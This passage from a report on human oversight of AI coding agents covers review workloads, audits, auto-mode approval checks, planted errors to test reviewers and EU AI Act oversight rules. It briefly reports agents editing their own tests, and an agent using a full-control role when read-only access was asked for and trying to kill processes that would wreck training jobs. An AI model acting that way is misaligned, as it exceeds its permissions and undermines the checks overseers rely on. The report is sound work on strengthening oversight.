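A person watching live could notice mistakes that nobody had foreseen, but few people could keep watching for long. The Nuro engineer told Vorwerck that an agent he once started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m., and he had three pull requests to review in the morning. Watching it would have meant staying up seven hours to see mostly routine work. Live monitoring makes more sense for a short, risky step, such as the few minutes when the agent sends the statements.

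Shukla and colleagues cite a 48-person study in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints to confirming everything at the end. This is evidence about what people find convenient, but they might prefer checkpoints even if these catch very few errors.

### After the work is finished

Reviewers can see the whole result before release, but there may be too much of it to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading a week's output would take 20 to 40 hours. The paper also notes that agents may change their own tests, so a reviewer with little time may want to read the test changes first.

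A reviewer can start from something other than the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should present whatever makes their work easiest to check, given the task and the user. For a data-processing program, this might be a page explaining how it handled missing values, and for a website, the page as visitors would see it. For the refunds, a useful display would show a sample of statements beside the shop's payment records. The developer should choose the sample, because an agent that has misunderstood partial refunds may pick only statements that don't include them.

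Audits can reveal what the other checks miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing a sample of the cases that the software did not flag. If a team thoroughly examines 300 unflagged actions and finds none that are dangerous, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are. But if the agents take 100,000 such actions a month, up to 1,000 could still be dangerous. An audit is therefore better at showing that the software misses many dangerous actions than at showing that it misses none.

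Audits also depend on records. The manager at Garner Health said that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of what the agents do) would be very dangerous.

### Thirty minutes for 300 actions

Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes for 300 actions, 15 of which are hard to reverse. They can spend six seconds on each of the 300 or two minutes on each of the 15. Assume that a six-second look catches 10% of dangerous actions and a two-minute look catches 60%. These rates are only illustrative, although 10% is not far from the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. If five of the 15 are dangerous, and all the other actions are harmless or easy to undo, the results are:

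| What the reviewer checks | Time per action | Dangerous actions on the list | Dangerous actions caught | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 actions | 6 seconds | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| The 15 that are hard to reverse | 2 minutes | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| The same list, but with a fifth of the dangerous actions missing | 2 minutes | 4 | 2.4 | 48% |

In the last row, the person or system that sorts the actions has misclassified one of the five dangerous actions as reversible, so nobody reviews it. Only 80% of the dangerous actions reach the list, and the reviewer catches 60% of those, so the overall catch rate is 80% × 60% = 48%.

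Selective checking catches more dangerous actions than checking everything as long as the sorting puts more than a sixth of them on the list, because catching 60% of that sixth means catching 10% overall. The team could raise the share caught from 48% back to 60% by sorting perfectly, or by giving the reviewer enough information to catch 75% of the dangerous actions on the list.

The reviewer could instead guard against sorting errors by doubling the list to 30 actions and spending one minute on each. Even if the longer list included every dangerous action, this would improve on the shorter list only if a one-minute look caught more than 48% of them.

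The reviewer might often have more time per action than in this example. When Anthropic had Claude classify tool calls made through its programming interface, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, 300 actions would include two or three irreversible ones, and the reviewer could give each at least ten minutes. But Claude had limited context for those judgements, and the share of irreversible actions is probably larger for a team that runs live systems.

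Deciding which actions need a human check is difficult because a command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Similarly, a script called "update statements" might edit a draft or email 4,000 customers.

Reviewers may also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge 125 agent actions, most chosen to be difficult. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 safe and would have wanted a person to check the other 38, while the "cautious" one considered only 45 safe and would have wanted checks on 80. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement. Real reviewers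 might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

The same paper simulated how long the list should be. It assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional one, down to a minimum of 20%. For a reviewer who could manage 25 reviews before tiring, the safest policy was to ask the reviewer to check 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer had to check them all. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best share rose to 72%. The exact percentages mean little because this pattern of fatigue wasn't measured in people, but they illustrate why the best length for a list depends on the reviewer.

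A tool could also learn from experience which actions to put on the list. Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, allows some actions silently, allows others but lists them in a summary, and stops to ask about the rest. The summary lets the developer spot actions that Hedwig sorted wrongly. Hedwig asks less often as the developer approves more actions, and treats an approval rate of 90% or above as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins.

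Reducing check-ins after repeated approvals is risky if people approve without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a typical user would qualify for fewer check-ins whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig also learns from denials and corrections, and developers can withdraw a permission it has inferred. A safer rule would count an approval only if the developer had opened the change or had recently caught a planted error in the same kind of change.

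### Automated checks as the default

Anthropic has moved most routine approvals from people to software. Auto mode has been the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. As a result, people see prompts mainly in sessions where something unusual is happening, so they have more reason to read them.

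Anthropic describes two mistakes that the check in auto mode stopped. In one, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. In the other, Claude tried to shut down so many processes that it would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The check would have been less likely to stop an edit that gave customers the wrong refund, because editing that file was part of the job.

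Besides the planted-command experiment, Anthropic supports the change with a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The difference may arise because people choose manual approval for their most dangerous work, not because automated checks prevent more harm. The sample also included only accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data for training and analysis, which may leave out many companies with sensitive systems.

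The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flag harmful attempts that the software blocked, they will flag more automated sessions in which no harm occurred, which lowers the share with serious harm. Anthropic doesn't say whether blocked attempts raise flags.

Other biases could make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If automated sessions contain more actions, they have more chances to go wrong, so the gap between modes could be larger per action than per session. A trial that assigned the mode at random and counted harm in all sessions, flagged or not, would resolve most of these problems.

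Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business-software company, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on live systems and checks each call by hand. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches it off when Claude reviews colleagues' code, so he can read each review before it goes out. Both save their attention for actions that affect other people or are hard to undo, much like the reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 15 actions.

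### Keeping reviewers effective

Even when people review only a short list of important actions, they must be able to spot what is wrong with them. One way to test this is to plant errors for reviewers to find. Airport security does something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. This measures the catch rate, gives screeners feedback and makes threats seem less rare.

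The evidence that seeded errors can measure oversight of agents is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. Anthropic's test planted only one command per person, so it couldn't show whether people learn from the ones they miss, but two earlier findings suggest they might. In laboratory searches for rare targets, adding short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped people catch more targets, though it also increased false alarms. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment recognised more silent defects after seeing which tasks they had failed.

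Seeded errors also take up reviewing time. Adding one to the list of 15 actions would cut the time for each from 120 seconds to about 113. If the catch rate rises in a straight line between the two assumed points (10% at six seconds and 60% at 120), the lost time would lower it from 60% to about 57%. To offset this, the seeded errors would have to make reviewers vigilant enough to raise the catch rate by more than three percentage points. Seeded errors are also useful for measuring the catch rate, but the measurement becomes precise only slowly. If a reviewer saw one seeded error per working day for about five months and caught 60 of 100, their true catch rate would be roughly 50% to 70%.

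The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If a team plants only deletion commands, its reviewers may become excellent at noticing deletions but no better at noticing wrong refunds. The trainees whom Bahner and colleagues exposed to missed alarms learned a similarly narrow lesson. Someone also has to keep a list of every planted error so that none reaches a customer.

Rotating reviewers could help when attention fades within a single stint. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people had become worse at catching the software's failures after about 20 minutes, which is less than the half hour in the worked example. However, a new reviewer has to learn what the agent is doing and how the shop handles refunds, so rotating tasks may work better than rotating people. The same developer could review for 20 minutes, write tests for a while and then return to the list.

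A team could also have two people review the same list. If each catches 60% of the problems and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because only 40% of 40% gets past both. If both trust the same misleading test results, they may catch little more than 60%. Having two people search together didn't help in the laboratory studies of rare targets, so the reviewers should probably work separately. These are inferences from other kinds of monitoring, and experiments with coding agents would have to confirm them.

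Periodic manual work is meant to preserve skill, not attention, and the Polish colonoscopy results suggest that it may not be enough without feedback. It is most useful if people practise what the check requires. For example, the developer could work out ten refund statements by hand once a month and compare them with the agent's. This would also show the developer which cases they had got wrong and serve as a small audit.

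Displays that show what changed are the only one of these aids with a recent randomised study involving coding agents. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, tested a diagram of a program's main parts that highlights the ones the agent has just modified. Sixteen developers used the same agent to add three features to an existing program, eight with the diagram and eight without. The results were mixed:

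| Median result | With the diagram | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Extra time on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Trust in the agent (out of 20) | 17 | 18 |

Both groups earned 44 points in total on questions about the features they had built, but their strengths differed. The group with the diagram earned 37 of its points for explaining how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 for the other group, which was better at finding exact places in the code. For a reviewer, knowing that the refund calculation also feeds the tax report may be more useful than remembering which file the calculation is in. But with eight people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

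The diagram also didn't ensure that people checked the agent's changes. The agent made 19 changes that updated the diagram, but users opened or searched for an affected part only nine times before making their next request. All eight participants admitted that they accepted at least some changes without really checking them, partly because they could see that the tests had passed. Everyone's code passed all the tests, and the researchers planted no faults, so the study doesn't show whether the diagram helps people catch errors. Hossain and colleagues' earlier experiment is more encouraging because people refused more unsafe requests when the prompt showed what an action would do.

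### Rules for developers and employers

Anthropic argues that it is too early for regulators to prescribe how people must oversee agents, for example by requiring a person to approve every action. It would prefer rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The worked example supports the objection to universal approval, since a reviewer with six seconds per action catches very little.

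Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this position. It sells agents that are more useful when they stop less often, and reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Its usage data didn't show that experienced users catch more faults after they stop approving each action. Even if Anthropic is right to oppose requiring approval for every action, that isn't a reason to reject other obligations. Anthropic recommends that companies monitor agents after release, give users trustworthy information about what agents are doing, and provide simple ways to intervene. It presents these as good practice and doesn't ask lawmakers to require them.

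The case for legal duties is that reviewers miss things mostly for reasons they don't control. The company that develops an agent decides what a prompt shows and which settings are on by default. The employer decides how many agents each person supervises, how much time they have and whether they may halt a release. A reviewer with 30 minutes for 300 actions can't fix any of this by trying harder. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and assume they don't need to worry about the AI once somebody is looking.

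The European Union's AI Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Its main rule on oversight covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

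- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

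Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve every action, so it is compatible with Anthropic's main objection. A provider could meet much of it with well-chosen permissions, a clear display and a reliable way to stop the agent. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent.

However, a system used for a high-risk purpose still counts as high-risk when a person reviews its decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines. The commentary adds that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by building an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs.

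Article 14 does less to ensure that oversight works. It sets no minimum catch rate, and a stop button helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Making people aware of automation bias may not achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and doesn't adequately address design and working context as its causes. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness is likely to be hard to enforce. Regulators could more easily check whether companies test reviewers with planted errors and report the results, but requiring such tests would give companies a reason to plant easy errors.

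None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

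Systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers often replace an agent's model within months, so agents may not stay exempt for long if regulators count a new model as a significant change.
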